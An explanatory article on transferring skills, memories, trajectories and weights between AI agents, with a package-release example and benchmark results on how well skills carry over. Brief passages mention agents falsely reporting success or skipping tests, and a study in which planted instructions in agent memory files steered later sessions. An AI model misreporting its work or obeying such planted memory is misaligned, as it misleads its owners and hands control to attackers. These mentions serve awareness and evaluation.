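# Transferring skills, memories and policies between AI agents, and checking the result

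## What one AI agent can inherit from another

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act on a computer by opening files, running commands and calling other programs. After several failed attempts at a task, an agent may find a procedure that works. Its owner can save that procedure and give it to a second agent, which then doesn't have to repeat the failures. The agent that learned the behaviour is the sending agent, the one that takes it over is the receiving agent, and the form in which the behaviour is passed on is its carrier. The four common carriers are a file of written instructions, a store of memories, training data from the sending agent's runs, and a model's numerical weights.

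A handover can go wrong without anyone noticing. The receiving agent may follow the inherited procedure badly, or follow it well but cause harm along the way, and still report success in its final message.

### Why a behaviour can fail to move

People commonly describe an agent as a model plus a harness, which is all the software around the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, traces this formula's popularity to an engineering series that Trivedy wrote in early 2026 for LangChain, a maker of agent software. The harness determines what text reaches the model, which tools the model may call, where the agent keeps its state and what permissions it has (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026). Two products on the same model can therefore behave quite differently, as Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting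 Right* points out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

In a hypothetical case, a coding agent has learned to release new versions of a software package to the public registry from which other people install it. Its early attempts went badly. It once published a build that lacked a folder of templates, and it had to move on to the next version number because the registry never accepts the same number twice. By the tenth release, it has a dependable routine. The owner now wants a second agent, running on a different company's model, to take over.

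The new model may not fill gaps in the instructions that the old one filled. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave the same written instructions to strong and weak models. The weak model did worse with the instructions than with none in six of eight pairings of a weak model with a benchmark. On a spreadsheet benchmark, Anthropic's spreadsheet instructions raised GPT-5.4 from 59.0 to 67.5 per cent of tasks passed and lowered GPT-5.4-mini from 48.0 to 39.5. Lan and colleagues think that the strong model inspects and verifies its work unprompted, so nobody notices that the instructions leave those steps out. This explanation has some support, because GPT-5.4-mini passed 51.5 per cent after they revised the instructions to spell out steps it had been missing. In the release example, "check the build" might be enough for the first agent but far too little for the second.

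Tools also differ between agents. Claude edits files with a search-and-replace tool, while OpenAI's Codex uses a mechanism called apply_patch (Willison 2026), so an instruction that names one of them may refer to a tool the other agent lacks. Habits from training can cause errors even when the tool's description is correct. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, reported that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added made-up fields when calling the edit tool of another harness, Pi, while the older models he tried did not. The edits were usually right, but Pi rejected the calls, and in one user's session Opus 4.8 failed this way about 20 per cent of the time. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained these models inside something like its own harness, Claude Code, which silently repairs such errors, but he can't confirm this because the models and the harness are closed.

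Agents may load saved memory from different files. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session and Codex loads AGENTS.md. A lesson saved in CLAUDE.md may therefore never reach Codex's model. Permissions are the most obvious obstacle. However well the receiving agent knows the routine, it cannot publish without a credential for the registry, and if its credential is broader than the sender's, it can do damage that the sender could not.

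### One routine in four carriers

A skill is a reusable written procedure, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it; the major vendors now follow a common format, Agent Skills. Stripped of formatting, the release skill might look like this:

```
Release the package
Use when: publishing a new version

1. Run the full test suite. Stop if any test fails.
2. Raise the version number. Never reuse an old one.
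3. Build, then install the build in an empty environment.
4. Publish, then check that the registry lists the new version.
```

Memory consists of facts or lessons from past work, which the agent stores outside the model and reads back later. Where the skill has rules, the memory store has incidents:

```
14 March  Registry refused 2.3.1 a second time. Released as 2.3.2.
14 March  2.3.1 lacked the templates folder. Tests had passed.
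2 April   Installing in an empty environment catches missing files.
```

A trajectory is the record of one run's observations, reasoning, tool calls and outcome. Ten releases produce ten trajectories, with the failed upload recorded somewhere in the middle of a long series of commands and build logs. A developer can pick out the good runs and train the receiving model to produce the same steps. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

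After that training, the routine is stored in the student's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as part of its policy (the mapping from situations to actions). A developer can't print the routine out, and no single weight corresponds to the rule about version numbers. The developer can copy either the whole model or an adapter, which is a smaller set of weights trained to work on top of a base model.

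| Carrier | Who can read it | How to edit it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill file | Anyone, and any model that takes text | Change a line | Delete the file and its copies |
| Memory store | Anyone, if the entries are plain text | Change an entry, and any others that repeat the lesson | Delete every entry that carries it |
| Trajectories for training | Anyone with the patience | Drop or rewrite runs before training | Delete them before training; afterwards the student keeps what it learned |
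| Weights | Nobody, in the sense of reading off a rule | Train further | Restore an earlier copy, or detach the adapter if there is one |

Text transfers across the widest range of agents. *SkillFM* (2026) points out that adapters are not directly portable between incompatible base models. It instead trains a generator on the runs of one small model, Qwen3-8B, to write skills as text. Those texts raised the success rates of GPT, Llama and Mistral agents on a benchmark of simulated household tasks by 21.53 to 43.43 percentage points. Text can also be short enough for a person to check. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used one model to propose edits to a skill and kept only those that raised a test score. The resulting skills were roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which takes a few minutes to read.

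Memory stores are harder to keep safe, because their entries keep influencing the agent long after anyone last looked at them. Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* describes a July 2026 study, *Bad Memory*, in which malicious instructions already planted in the memory files of Claude Code and Codex affected later sessions. A reviewer can read every line of a trajectory and still not know what a student model will learn from it, since some traits pass through training data without being visible in it.

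An owner can change the carrier later, however. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned the lessons of many trajectories into written skills, so an owner who has only logs can still hand over a document that people can read and correct. Skills from the runs of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model improved a 122-billion-parameter one by up to 57.65 percentage points on a benchmark of questions about tables.

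### Three separate questions

If the second agent takes over and reports that version 2.4.0 is out, the report alone doesn't show that the release succeeded. Somebody has to look in the registry and install the package. Anthropic's guide to evaluation distinguishes the transcript from the outcome in the same way, using the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

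A working package does not show whether the agent did anything it should not have done. The package would install even if the agent had skipped the tests or uploaded a file of passwords along with the code. For this reason, Dong and colleagues keep the complete log of each test run.

Good behaviour also doesn't show where it came from. The receiving model may have known how to release packages before the transfer, or the skill file in its folder may be an altered copy of the one the owner approved. Checking this requires provenance, the record of who made an item, by what process and from what sources. Provenance doesn't determine whether the item works, since a weaker model may be unable to use a file with a flawless record, while a file from a stranger may work perfectly.

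### The three-way comparison

A new agent that publishes nine releases out of ten correctly with an inherited skill might have done as well without it. To find out, a tester can use the three-way comparison, which runs the receiving agent on the same tasks with no added item, with the inherited item, and with an item that the agent built itself or that someone else built from the agent's own runs.

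Testing the receiving agent with no item shows whether it could already do the task. It also exposes harm, as in the results of Lan and colleagues, where the inherited instructions lowered scores. Testing the agent with its own item helps avoid crediting the sender with a gain that the receiver could have reached by practising alone. This second test also helps explain failures. If an agent succeeds with its own skill but fails with the inherited one, the fault lies in the transfer. If it fails with both, the task may be beyond it.

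Yang and colleagues report all three scores for several moves. In their experiments, an agent's "own" skill is one that their editing method produced for that agent. Both moves between harnesses in this selection used GPT-5.5.

| Move | Tasks | Nothing | Inherited | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1% | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | Spreadsheets | 23.5% | 26.5% | 42.5% |
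| Codex to Claude Code | Spreadsheets | 22.1% | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| Codex to Claude Code | Mathematics | 40.8% | 42.4% | 56.5% |

Every inherited skill in the table beats having no skill, so a study that compared only those two conditions could report four successes. The last column, where each agent uses a skill of its own, shows how much the transfers differed. GPT-5.4-mini gained most of what its own skill would have given it, while GPT-5.4-nano gained 3 points out of a possible 19. The spreadsheet skill moved from Codex to Claude Code with no visible loss, but the mathematics skill lost nearly all its benefit on the same route.

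The comparison in the "own" column means more when the receiver's own item is good. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents wrote skills in one session, and a fresh agent received only the finished files. In all three configurations tested, these skills lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skill, while skills selected by people raised them by 18.2 to 24.8. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) found that when agents wrote up whole tasks as skills, results mostly fell below the baseline without memory, though skills for smaller subtasks raised results on average. Almost any inherited skill would look good compared with self-written skills that weak. Yang and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, because they used the same method to produce both the inherited skill and the receiver's own.

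The test in which the agent is given nothing has a weakness too, because the agent may still have access to earlier notes. Harnesses load project notes automatically, and an agent that released the package yesterday may have left itself a note about version numbers. The benchmark design of Dong and colleagues therefore gives each such run a new session, working directory and memory space, and keeps anything a run produces out of later runs. They had published only the design, not results, but the precaution applies to any comparison of this kind.

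### From copied networks to shared files

The oldest of these transfers involved policies. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, trained new "student" networks on the outputs of "teacher" networks that had learned to play Atari games. Students with 15 times fewer parameters played about as well as their teachers, and one larger student that learned ten games at once reached 89.3 per cent of the ten teachers' combined score. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, argued that in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, new agents should normally build on old ones, even when their architectures differ. On ten Atari games, they gave students one fortieth of their teachers' training. A student that started from scratch reached about 39 per cent of its teacher's score. Of the six transfer methods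 they compared, only their own produced students that outscored their teachers.

Language models made it possible for agents to pass on something other than weights. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that played Minecraft and saved each working program to a skill library after a second instance of GPT-4 had checked the result. They also gave the library to a different agent, AutoGPT. Without the library, AutoGPT failed all four test tasks; with it, AutoGPT solved three of them at least once, succeeding in 4 of 12 attempts overall. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so the test changed the harness but not the model. It was less clear whether written guidance would still work with a different model, and *EvoSkill* (2026) notes that prompts tuned for one setting often did worse when the model or the tasks changed. Anthropic and OpenAI nonetheless opened public collections of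 skills in 2025, and by late 2026, according to Dong and colleagues, every major agent harness supported them. Public exchanges such as EvoMap followed, where agents share solutions with strangers' agents.

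## Writing a procedure down as a skill file

The release routine is so far only a few lines of text. The owner can save it in the Agent Skills format so that other harnesses can find and use it. Anthropic developed the format and, according to the software company Strapi, released it as an open standard on 18 December 2025.

A skill in this format is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in it, SKILL.md, and recommends places for everything else. The release skill might look like this:

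```
release-package/
  SKILL.md                        purpose and steps
  scripts/check_build.py          code the agent can run
  references/registry-errors.md   details to look up
  assets/                         templates and data files
```

SKILL.md opens with a header that has two required fields, a name and a description. The name can have up to 64 characters (lowercase letters, digits and hyphens) and must match the folder name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions come below the header, and the format has no rules for them.

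The harness loads the folder in stages. When a session starts, it shows the model only the name and description of each installed skill. These take up about 100 tokens per skill, or around 5,000 for fifty skills. If the model selects a skill for a task, the harness loads that skill's whole SKILL.md, which should stay under 500 lines and 5,000 tokens. The agent opens the other files only when it needs them. It can also run a script without loading the code into the model's context, as Anthropic explains in its guide for skill authors.

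A lot therefore depends on the description. *Agent Skill best practices*, a guide for users of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, warns that the model has only the description to go on before it activates a skill. If the description is vague, an agent may improvise a release even though a good procedure is available. An agent can also miss material after it opens a skill. Claude sometimes previews only the first part of a file that another reference file pointed to, so Anthropic advises authors to link every file directly from SKILL.md.

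The format comes with a validation tool that checks only the header and the naming rules, so a skill can pass even if its instructions are wrong.

### Adoption, and what the harness still decides

The format moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral home for shared agent standards, on 22 October 2026. A steering committee with members from several organisations now guides it. According to the foundation's own figures, which Jones gave when announcing the move in *Agent Skills*, more than 70 agent platforms support the format, and people have published over 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. The last two numbers come from a single registry, skills.sh. An installation shows that somebody wanted a skill, but not that an agent ever loaded it or performed better with it.

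Some companies use the format to share skills between different agents. Jones describes how engineers at Block, a payments company, run skills from an internal collection of hundreds in Goose, Codex, Claude or Amp, as they prefer. GitHub (2026) launched a preview of a command that installs the same skill into Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI or Antigravity. The user changes only the agent's name, and the command handles differences such as Copilot's separate folders for GitHub project skills and personal ones.

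Strapi goes too far, however, in claiming that a skill built for Claude "works identically" on the other platforms. Griffiths (2026), in *Build once, run on any agent*, describes tools and permissions as specific to the host, which is the harness that runs the skill. The specification itself leaves several things open:

- **Tools.** An optional field, `allowed-tools`, lists tools that the agent may use without asking. The field is experimental and support for it varies. The specification's example approves certain commands in a tool called Bash, which means little to a harness whose tool has another name.
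- **Scripts.** Which programming languages will run depends on the agent.
- **Access.** A `compatibility` field can state that a skill needs the internet or a certain program, but it can't supply either. There is no field for credentials.

The second agent's owner therefore has to arrange access to the registry separately. A skill can also bring too much permission. If a harness applies `allowed-tools`, a skill from a stranger comes with tool approvals that its new user never chose.

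### How long a skill should be

Wang, Ren and Zhang (2026), in *From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes*, tested whether a long skill is worth its length. They took the same experience and packaged it in two ways. One was a skill of about 2,500 tokens, with an overview, a workflow, pitfalls, notes on error handling, examples and scripts. The other was a "strategy gene" of about 230 tokens, which they define as a tuple:

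```
g = (m, u, π, α, c, v)
```

Here *m* stands for the signals, such as keywords, that match the gene to a task; *u* for a short summary; *π* for a few strategic steps; and *α* for warnings about known mistakes, which begin with AVOID. The optional parts are *c*, for constraints on execution, and *v*, for checks that software can run. GEP, the company EvoMap's protocol, adds an identifier, a version and a hash (a fingerprint of the content) so that programs can compare and revise genes.

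One of their tasks was to write a program that reads ultraviolet and visible light spectra, finds the peaks and reports each peak's properties. These include its FWHM, the width of the peak at half its height. The models understood the task but got the units wrong. The library function that finds peaks expects distances as a number of samples, and some programs gave it wavelengths. Here is the gene, with all but the last line lightly reworded:

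```
Keywords: UV-Vis, finding peaks, FWHM, units
Summary:  Find the peaks and get their properties right in wavelengths
Strategy:
1. Pick out peaks by their prominence
2. Turn min_distance into a number of samples first
3. AVOID: Report FWHM only after converting peak_widths outputs
   back to wavelength units
```

Read literally, the last line means the model should avoid the correct order. It's easy to make this kind of mistake when compressing text, and a reader who doesn't know the subject would miss this one.

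The study consisted of 4,590 trials on 45 scientific coding tasks. In each trial, a model received the task, with or without guidance in the prompt, and wrote one Python program. The program ran in an isolated environment, and its score was the share of the task's checkpoints that it passed.

| Guidance | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 41.8% | 51.0% | |
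| Skill (about 2,500 tokens) | 50.7% | 49.0% | 49.9% | −1.1 |
| Gene (about 230 tokens) | 59.9% | 48.2% | 54.0% | +3.0 |

The averages hide a large difference between the two models. All of the gene's gain came from Flash Lite, the weaker model, which did slightly better still with the long skill. The skill's average is poor only because Pro lost 9.4 points with it. Lan and colleagues found the opposite with their spreadsheet instructions, which helped the stronger model and hurt the weaker one, so these two studies don't support a simple rule about which models can cope with long instructions.

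When Wang and colleagues tested the skill's sections one at a time, only the workflow clearly helped, and the overview seriously hurt performance. Cutting skill fragments to roughly the gene's length recovered much of the loss but not all. Adding examples to the gene lowered its average from 54.0 to 52.0 per cent, and adding notes on programming interfaces lowered it to 51.5. In a separate comparison, a gene containing only failure warnings scored 54.4 per cent, against 49.8 with no guidance. A gene that recommended the wrong algorithm lowered the average to 48.8.

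Other results are harder to explain. Keywords alone scored 53.5 per cent, so adding the steps that supposedly make a gene work raised the score by only half a point. Two genes chosen to complement each other scored 44.9 per cent, far below two that conflicted (53.2), and a gene with excessive restrictions scored higher than the original. The main tables give no margins of error. The score without guidance differs by 1.2 points between comparisons, and a gain of 3 points isn't much larger than that.

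The study also has narrower limits. It used two models from one family, and they could not run and repair their programs. The whole skill went into the prompt, whereas a harness that loads skills in stages would have left much of the supporting material in separate files. One of the three authors works at EvoMap, which has a commercial interest in genes. The authors also report that an agent that kept revising its genes scored 27.14 per cent on CritPt, a physics benchmark, against 17.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But the agent had memory and a repair loop, which the underlying model lacked, so the genes may explain only part of the difference.

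Leaving out background explanation has more support than using genes, because Anthropic gives much the same advice from its own experience. Its guide compares two instructions for extracting text from a PDF: a 150-token version that starts by explaining what a PDF is, and a 50-token version that goes straight to the code. Anthropic assumes by default that Claude is already very smart. That assumption may be less safe for a skill that will move to a smaller model, since the revision that helped GPT-5.4-mini in Lan and colleagues' work added steps. A writer can usually cut explanations of what things are but should keep any steps that a model might skip.

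### How much of a task one skill should cover

The owner could write one skill for the whole release, or a smaller one just for installing a build in an empty environment and looking for missing files. Feng and colleagues compared these options in a controlled experiment, and their results favoured smaller skills. Their agents wrote skills from tasks they had just attempted and retrieved up to five at a time for later ones. The researchers kept the instructions for writing skills the same, but varied whether a skill covered a task or a subtask and whether it was text or a Python function.

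They ran eleven models on three benchmarks: 417 tasks in simulated phone and web apps, 300 with office documents and 92 in data science. These are the average success rates:

| Agent | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| One skill per subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

The second agent also planned its work in subtasks, which helped it even without skills, so the fair comparison is along each row. Skills for whole tasks lowered scores by 1.2 points as text and 4.1 as code, while skills for subtasks raised them by 1.9 as text and 0.5 as code. To check that the planning wasn't responsible, Feng and colleagues gave the subtask skills to the agent that worked on whole tasks. That agent did better with the subtask skills than with its own on every benchmark.

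The gains are generally small, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals with and without skills overlap. Some of the losses are large. On the app benchmark, whole-task code skills lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 27.3 to 1.0 per cent, though whole-task text skills raised Qwen3-235B's from 7.4 to 18.0 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, scored 77.5 per cent on the same benchmark with subtask skills in code and 72.4 per cent with subtask skills in text. Code was also narrowly ahead on the office tasks. The advantage of text may therefore shrink as models improve, but one model is weak evidence.

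Feng and colleagues suggest that a reusable skill must be close to some real task and also relevant to many. They measure both with the similarity between a skill's text and the descriptions of *N* tasks, where *c*ⱼ is the similarity to task *j*:

```
specificity  = Pr[ max_j c_j ≥ cos(t_i, t_k) ]
abstractness = exp H(softmax(c / 0.1)) / N
utility      = specificity × abstractness
```

Specificity is the probability that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two random tasks, *t*ᵢ and *t*ₖ, are to each other. For abstractness, the softmax function turns the skill's similarities to the tasks into shares that add up to one, and the entropy *H* measures how evenly those shares are spread. A skill tied to the release of version 2.3.2 would be specific but not abstract, while "be careful when publishing" would be abstract but not specific.

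Agents succeeded more often when the skills they retrieved had a higher average utility. The subtask agent's success rate rose from 22.8 per cent in the lowest-utility group of tasks to 31.0 per cent in the highest. This may have been because agents retrieve better-matched skills for easy tasks, so Feng and colleagues split each library at its median utility and reran the same tasks with each half separately. The high-utility half did better. An owner can calculate the utility score without running an agent, but it measures relevance rather than truth. A skill that told the agent to reuse old version numbers would probably score about as well as one that forbade it.

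In this study, each model used skills from its own runs. The results show what carries over from one task to another, and a skill moved to a different agent also has to carry over to new tasks.

### When code is the better form

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success with skills saved as code. Its benchmark has 126 tasks in 21 families, and each task repeats similar work on three to five items, such as writing encyclopedia entries for several dog breeds. An agent that has found a working series of tool calls for one breed can save it as a function and call it for the rest. A verifier rejects functions that have syntax errors or whose output is mostly blanks, zeros or "Unknown", and it returns details when a function crashes.

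With saved skills, GPT-5.2 completed 114 tasks instead of 109. On the tasks that it completed both ways, it used 79 per cent fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues then took skills from one difficulty level and supplied them, unchanged, for tasks at another level in the same family:

| Model | Skills moved | Tasks solved without | Tasks solved with | Skill calls that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Easy to hard | 20 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 100% |
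| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Hard to easy | 60 of 63 | 60 of 63 | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easy to hard | 16 of 21 | 19 of 21 | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard to easy | 55 of 63 | 60 of 63 | 100% |

A function can run without error and still return a useless result. Chen and colleagues saw this when they let skills call other skills. Individual calls often succeeded 95 to 99 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.2's success rate on whole tasks fell from 90 to 79 per cent. In one case, a skill returned an empty field for a rare dog breed, which crashed the skill that had called it and made the whole task fail.

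The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Chen and colleagues also succeeded with small units, since a function that handles one dog breed is a subtask skill. Their functions came from successful runs and passed a check before reuse, whereas Feng and colleagues also kept skills from failed tasks and removed code mainly when it would not load. The tasks in a SkillCraft family are also far more alike than the office and data-science tasks. Code suits steps that are the same every time and have been tested.

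Neither study measured the added difficulty of moving a skill to another harness. SkillCraft's functions call particular tools through its own interface, so they would fail in a harness without those tools. A written instruction to look up the breed would still make sense there. Code is safer to transfer if it relies only on widely available software and its author lists its requirements.

### The release skill, written badly and well

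Here is a version that the first agent might have produced after its tenth release:

```
---
name: Release_Helper
description: Helps with releases.
---
Releasing is how software reaches its users. Packages live in a
registry, a public service from which people install them, so it
is important to be careful.
```

Use apply_patch to change the version number. Check the build,
then publish with the token in /home/ana/.token. On 14 March
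2.3.1 went wrong and we released 2.3.2. If publishing fails,
fix the problem and try again.
```

The first agent could probably work with this, since it has Ana's files and the right editing tool. A better version for the second agent would be:

```
---
name: release-package
description: Publishes a new version of this package to the public
  registry. Use when the user asks to release, publish or ship a
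  version. Not for internal test builds.
compatibility: Needs Python, network access and publishing rights
---
1. Run the full test suite. Stop if any test fails.
2. Choose a version number that the registry has never accepted
   and set it in the package's settings.
3. Run scripts/check_build.py unchanged. Stop if it reports an error.
4. Publish the exact files that step 3 checked. Do not rebuild.
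5. Install the new version from the registry in an empty
   environment. Report success only if this works.
```

AVOID: retrying with a number that the registry has accepted.
AVOID: taking passed tests as proof that no files are missing.
```

The old name broke the format's rules because it had capitals and an underscore. The new description uses words that a user might type, and it excludes a similar job that the skill would be wrong for. The new version also leaves out the explanation of what a registry is, because any model that can publish a package doesn't need it.

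The bad version specified `apply_patch`, which Claude Code doesn't have. Step 2 now describes only the result, so the agent can choose the tool. The path to Ana's token is also gone, because it would be useless on another machine and the second agent should have its own credential. The `compatibility` line includes an instruction for the new owner to arrange one.

"Check the build" is now a script that builds the package, installs it in an empty environment and fails if the templates folder is missing. Anthropic advises authors to give an agent less freedom where an operation is fragile, and its example is a database migration that Claude must run with one exact command. Step 4 is strict for the same reason, since a new build might differ from the one that passed the script's checks. Step 2 stays in words because choosing a version number needs some judgement.

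The story about 14 March is now two warnings that apply to every release. "Try again" was dangerous advice because an agent could follow it by submitting the same number repeatedly. In the new step 5, the agent checks the registry before claiming success. Feng and colleagues' evidence suggests that the owner could also move the build check into a separate skill, so that an agent preparing an internal build could use it too.

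The new version still depends on guesses about what another agent will overlook. Anthropic recommends first running the agent without a skill to see where it fails, then turning those failures into at least three test cases and writing just enough to pass them. The writer should then test the skill in a fresh session and with every model that will use it, because instructions that work for Anthropic's large model Opus may not be detailed enough for the smaller Haiku.

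## Measuring whether a skill works in a different agent

A carefully rewritten release skill may still be of little use to the second agent, and the only way to find out is to run it there. Several research groups ran this kind of test on a larger scale in 2026. They built skills from one model's runs, gave them to other models and counted the tasks those models solved. The skills helped more often than they hurt, but the size of the benefit varied greatly between the receiving models.

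### How much of the gain survives

A single ratio combines the scores from the three-way comparison:

```
retained gain = (inherited − nothing) / (own − nothing)
```

Retained gain is 100 per cent if the inherited skill helps as much as the receiver's own, and negative if it does harm. The ratio makes sense only when the receiver's own skill clearly helps. In the *SkillsBench* experiment, self-written skills lowered scores, so the denominator would have been negative.

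*SKILLREVISE* (2026) reports all three scores for four receivers. In its method, GPT-5.5 first writes a skill for one task before any agent has tried it. An agent then attempts the task with the skill, and an automatic checker tests the result. If the agent fails, GPT-5.5 edits the skill to address the failed checks while keeping what already worked, and the agent tries again. This repeats until the agent passes, up to three rounds, and the method keeps the best version of the skill.

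The sending agent was GPT-5.5 in Codex. Its finished skills went to four other models in Claude Code, on 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved:

| Receiver | Nothing | Inherited | Own | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 | 17/25 = 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 | 13/24 = 54% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 | 3/17 = 18% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 | 5/20 = 25% |

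Opus and Kimi each solved 16 tasks without skills. With GPT-5.5's skills, Opus solved 17 more and Kimi only three more. Opus gained 25 tasks with its own skills, so GPT-5.5's skills gave it 68 per cent of that gain. One extra success would have moved Kimi's percentage by 6 points, so the order of Kimi and Qwen means little. The gap between those two and Opus is much less likely to be due to chance.

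GPT-5.5 also wrote the "own" skills, but revised them in response to the receiver's failures instead of its own. The table therefore measures the value of fitting a skill to the agent that will use it.

It also inflates the "own" column. The receiver had up to four attempts at the task while GPT-5.5 revised the skill, and a single pass counted as success. A model with a one-in-five chance of passing would pass at least once in four independent attempts 59 per cent of the time, even if the revisions didn't help. The inherited skill was fixed, so the receiver didn't get repeated attempts with it. The true retained gains are therefore probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

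### The effect of choosing tasks the sender had solved

All 57 tasks were ones that GPT-5.5 had solved. This excludes skills that failed even in the agent they were written for, and tasks that may be too hard for any of the models. The results therefore apply to skills with a record of success, the kind an owner usually wants to transfer, and overstate how often a randomly chosen skill would help.

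The paper's other results allow a rough estimate of the bias. In its main experiment, each receiver without a skill solved exactly as many of the 86 SkillsBench tasks as it did of the 57. The 57 therefore seem to be part of the 86, and no receiver seems to have solved any of the other 29 unaided. (GPT-5.5 solved only 53 of the 86, so the 57 must include a few tasks from other runs.) With their own revised skills, Opus and DeepSeek each solved three of the other 29, Kimi four and Qwen one.

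If GPT-5.5's skills would have solved none of the 29 tasks, Opus would keep 17 of 28 possible gains (61 per cent), DeepSeek 48 per cent, Qwen 24 per cent and Kimi 14 per cent. The choice of tasks therefore changes retained gain only modestly. It changes the plain success rate more, because 33 solved tasks are 58 per cent of 57 but only 38 per cent of 86.

Each skill also belonged to a single task, and the receivers only repeated that task. In the release example, this would be like asking the second agent to publish version 2.3.2 again from the same starting point, when the owner needs it to publish 2.4.0.

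### Passing a test in one agent and failing in another

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, tested skills on new tasks. Their method collects a model's successful and failed runs, compares failures with similar successes and writes one skill for the whole benchmark from the differences. The skill must then pass a validation gate, a test that decides whether an agent may use it. The model attempts a separate set of tasks with and without the skill. A task that it solves only with the skill counts as a repair, and one that it solves only without the skill counts as a regression:

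```
net gain = repairs − regressions
pass if net gain ≥ max(2, 5% of the tasks, rounded up)
```

On 100 tasks, a skill that repairs 12 and breaks 8 has a net gain of 4 and fails the gate, which requires 5. The method tries up to eight versions and submits the best one to the gate. If that version fails, the agent works without a skill.

Keeping the best version instead of the newest made a large difference. By the eighth round, the newest version averaged 3.1 points below the score without a skill, while the best one so far was 8.1 points above it. Some of that 8.1-point gain is luck, since the highest of eight noisy scores tends to be too high.

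The gate stopped a skill that would have cut Qwen-2.5-7B's success on programming problems from 25.3 to 16.0 per cent. But it also made mistakes, such as accepting a skill for Llama-3.1-8B that, across 255 new household tasks, turned 51 failures into successes and 57 successes into failures.

Ma and colleagues then moved skills between six models on four benchmarks, which covered household tasks, simulated science experiments, web navigation and social interaction. They tested 24 skills, one from each model for each benchmark, in the other five models, using 100 tasks per test. In 70 per cent of the 120 pairings, the receiving model did at least as well as it did without a skill. In 42 per cent, it improved by more than 5 percentage points.

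The 70 per cent figure overstates how often real skills did no harm, because Ma and colleagues counted each skill that failed the gate as an empty skill, which changes nothing by definition. Each rejected skill therefore added five pairings to the "no worse" group. They don't state how many of the 24 skills failed. If four did, 20 of the 84 harmless pairings were automatic, and real skills did no harm in 64 of the other 100 pairings. In that case, excluding the empty skills would also raise the share of large gains from 42 to about 50 per cent.

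The other 36 pairings don't depend on that assumption. In each, a skill passed the gate in the sending agent but lowered the receiver's score. Some of these losses may be only a task or two out of 100, which could easily be chance. Still, an owner who relies on the sender's test results takes a considerable risk, and rerunning the gate with the receiver takes little effort.

### A skill or a record of the runs

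The owner could also skip the skill and give the second agent a tidied record of what the first one did. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a workflow memory in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. They made both a skill and a workflow memory from the same Codex runs, and Gemini CLI then used each. The model changed along with the harness, from GPT-5.3-Codex to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment can therefore compare how well the two forms transfer, but it can't separate the effect of the new harness from that of the new model.

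Their main experiment compared the two forms within each agent. It also varied the runs behind them, from five successes to five failures. These are the success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks:

| Agent | Source runs | Nothing | Workflow memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 successes | 59.4% | 44.5% | 75.5% |
| Codex | 5 failures | 59.4% | 28.4% | 51.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 5 successes | 50.0% | 62.3% | 79.2% |
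| Gemini CLI | 5 failures | 50.0% | 52.3% | 47.7% |

Agents scored an average of 6.06 points higher with skills than with workflow memories in matched comparisons across three benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.76 to 11.36. In some cases, workflow memories did better. On Terminal-Bench Pro, a related benchmark, Gemini CLI scored 64.6 per cent with a workflow memory made from three successes and two failures, and 54.6 per cent with the corresponding skill.

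Agents ran out of time more often with the longer records, in 10.6 per cent of runs with a workflow memory compared with 4.4 per cent with a skill. Some of this difference may come from how each was delivered, because the researchers put the workflow memory straight into the prompt but left the skill in a file for the agent to open.

### Whose runs make the best skill

The best sender may be a weaker model. In the transfers by Ma and colleagues, the skills that helped other models most with household tasks came from the runs of Qwen-2.5-7B, which had solved 69 per cent of such tasks unaided in the main experiment, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the skills, whichever model was the sender, so the advantage must come from the runs. A model that often fails may give the method more failures to compare with successes.

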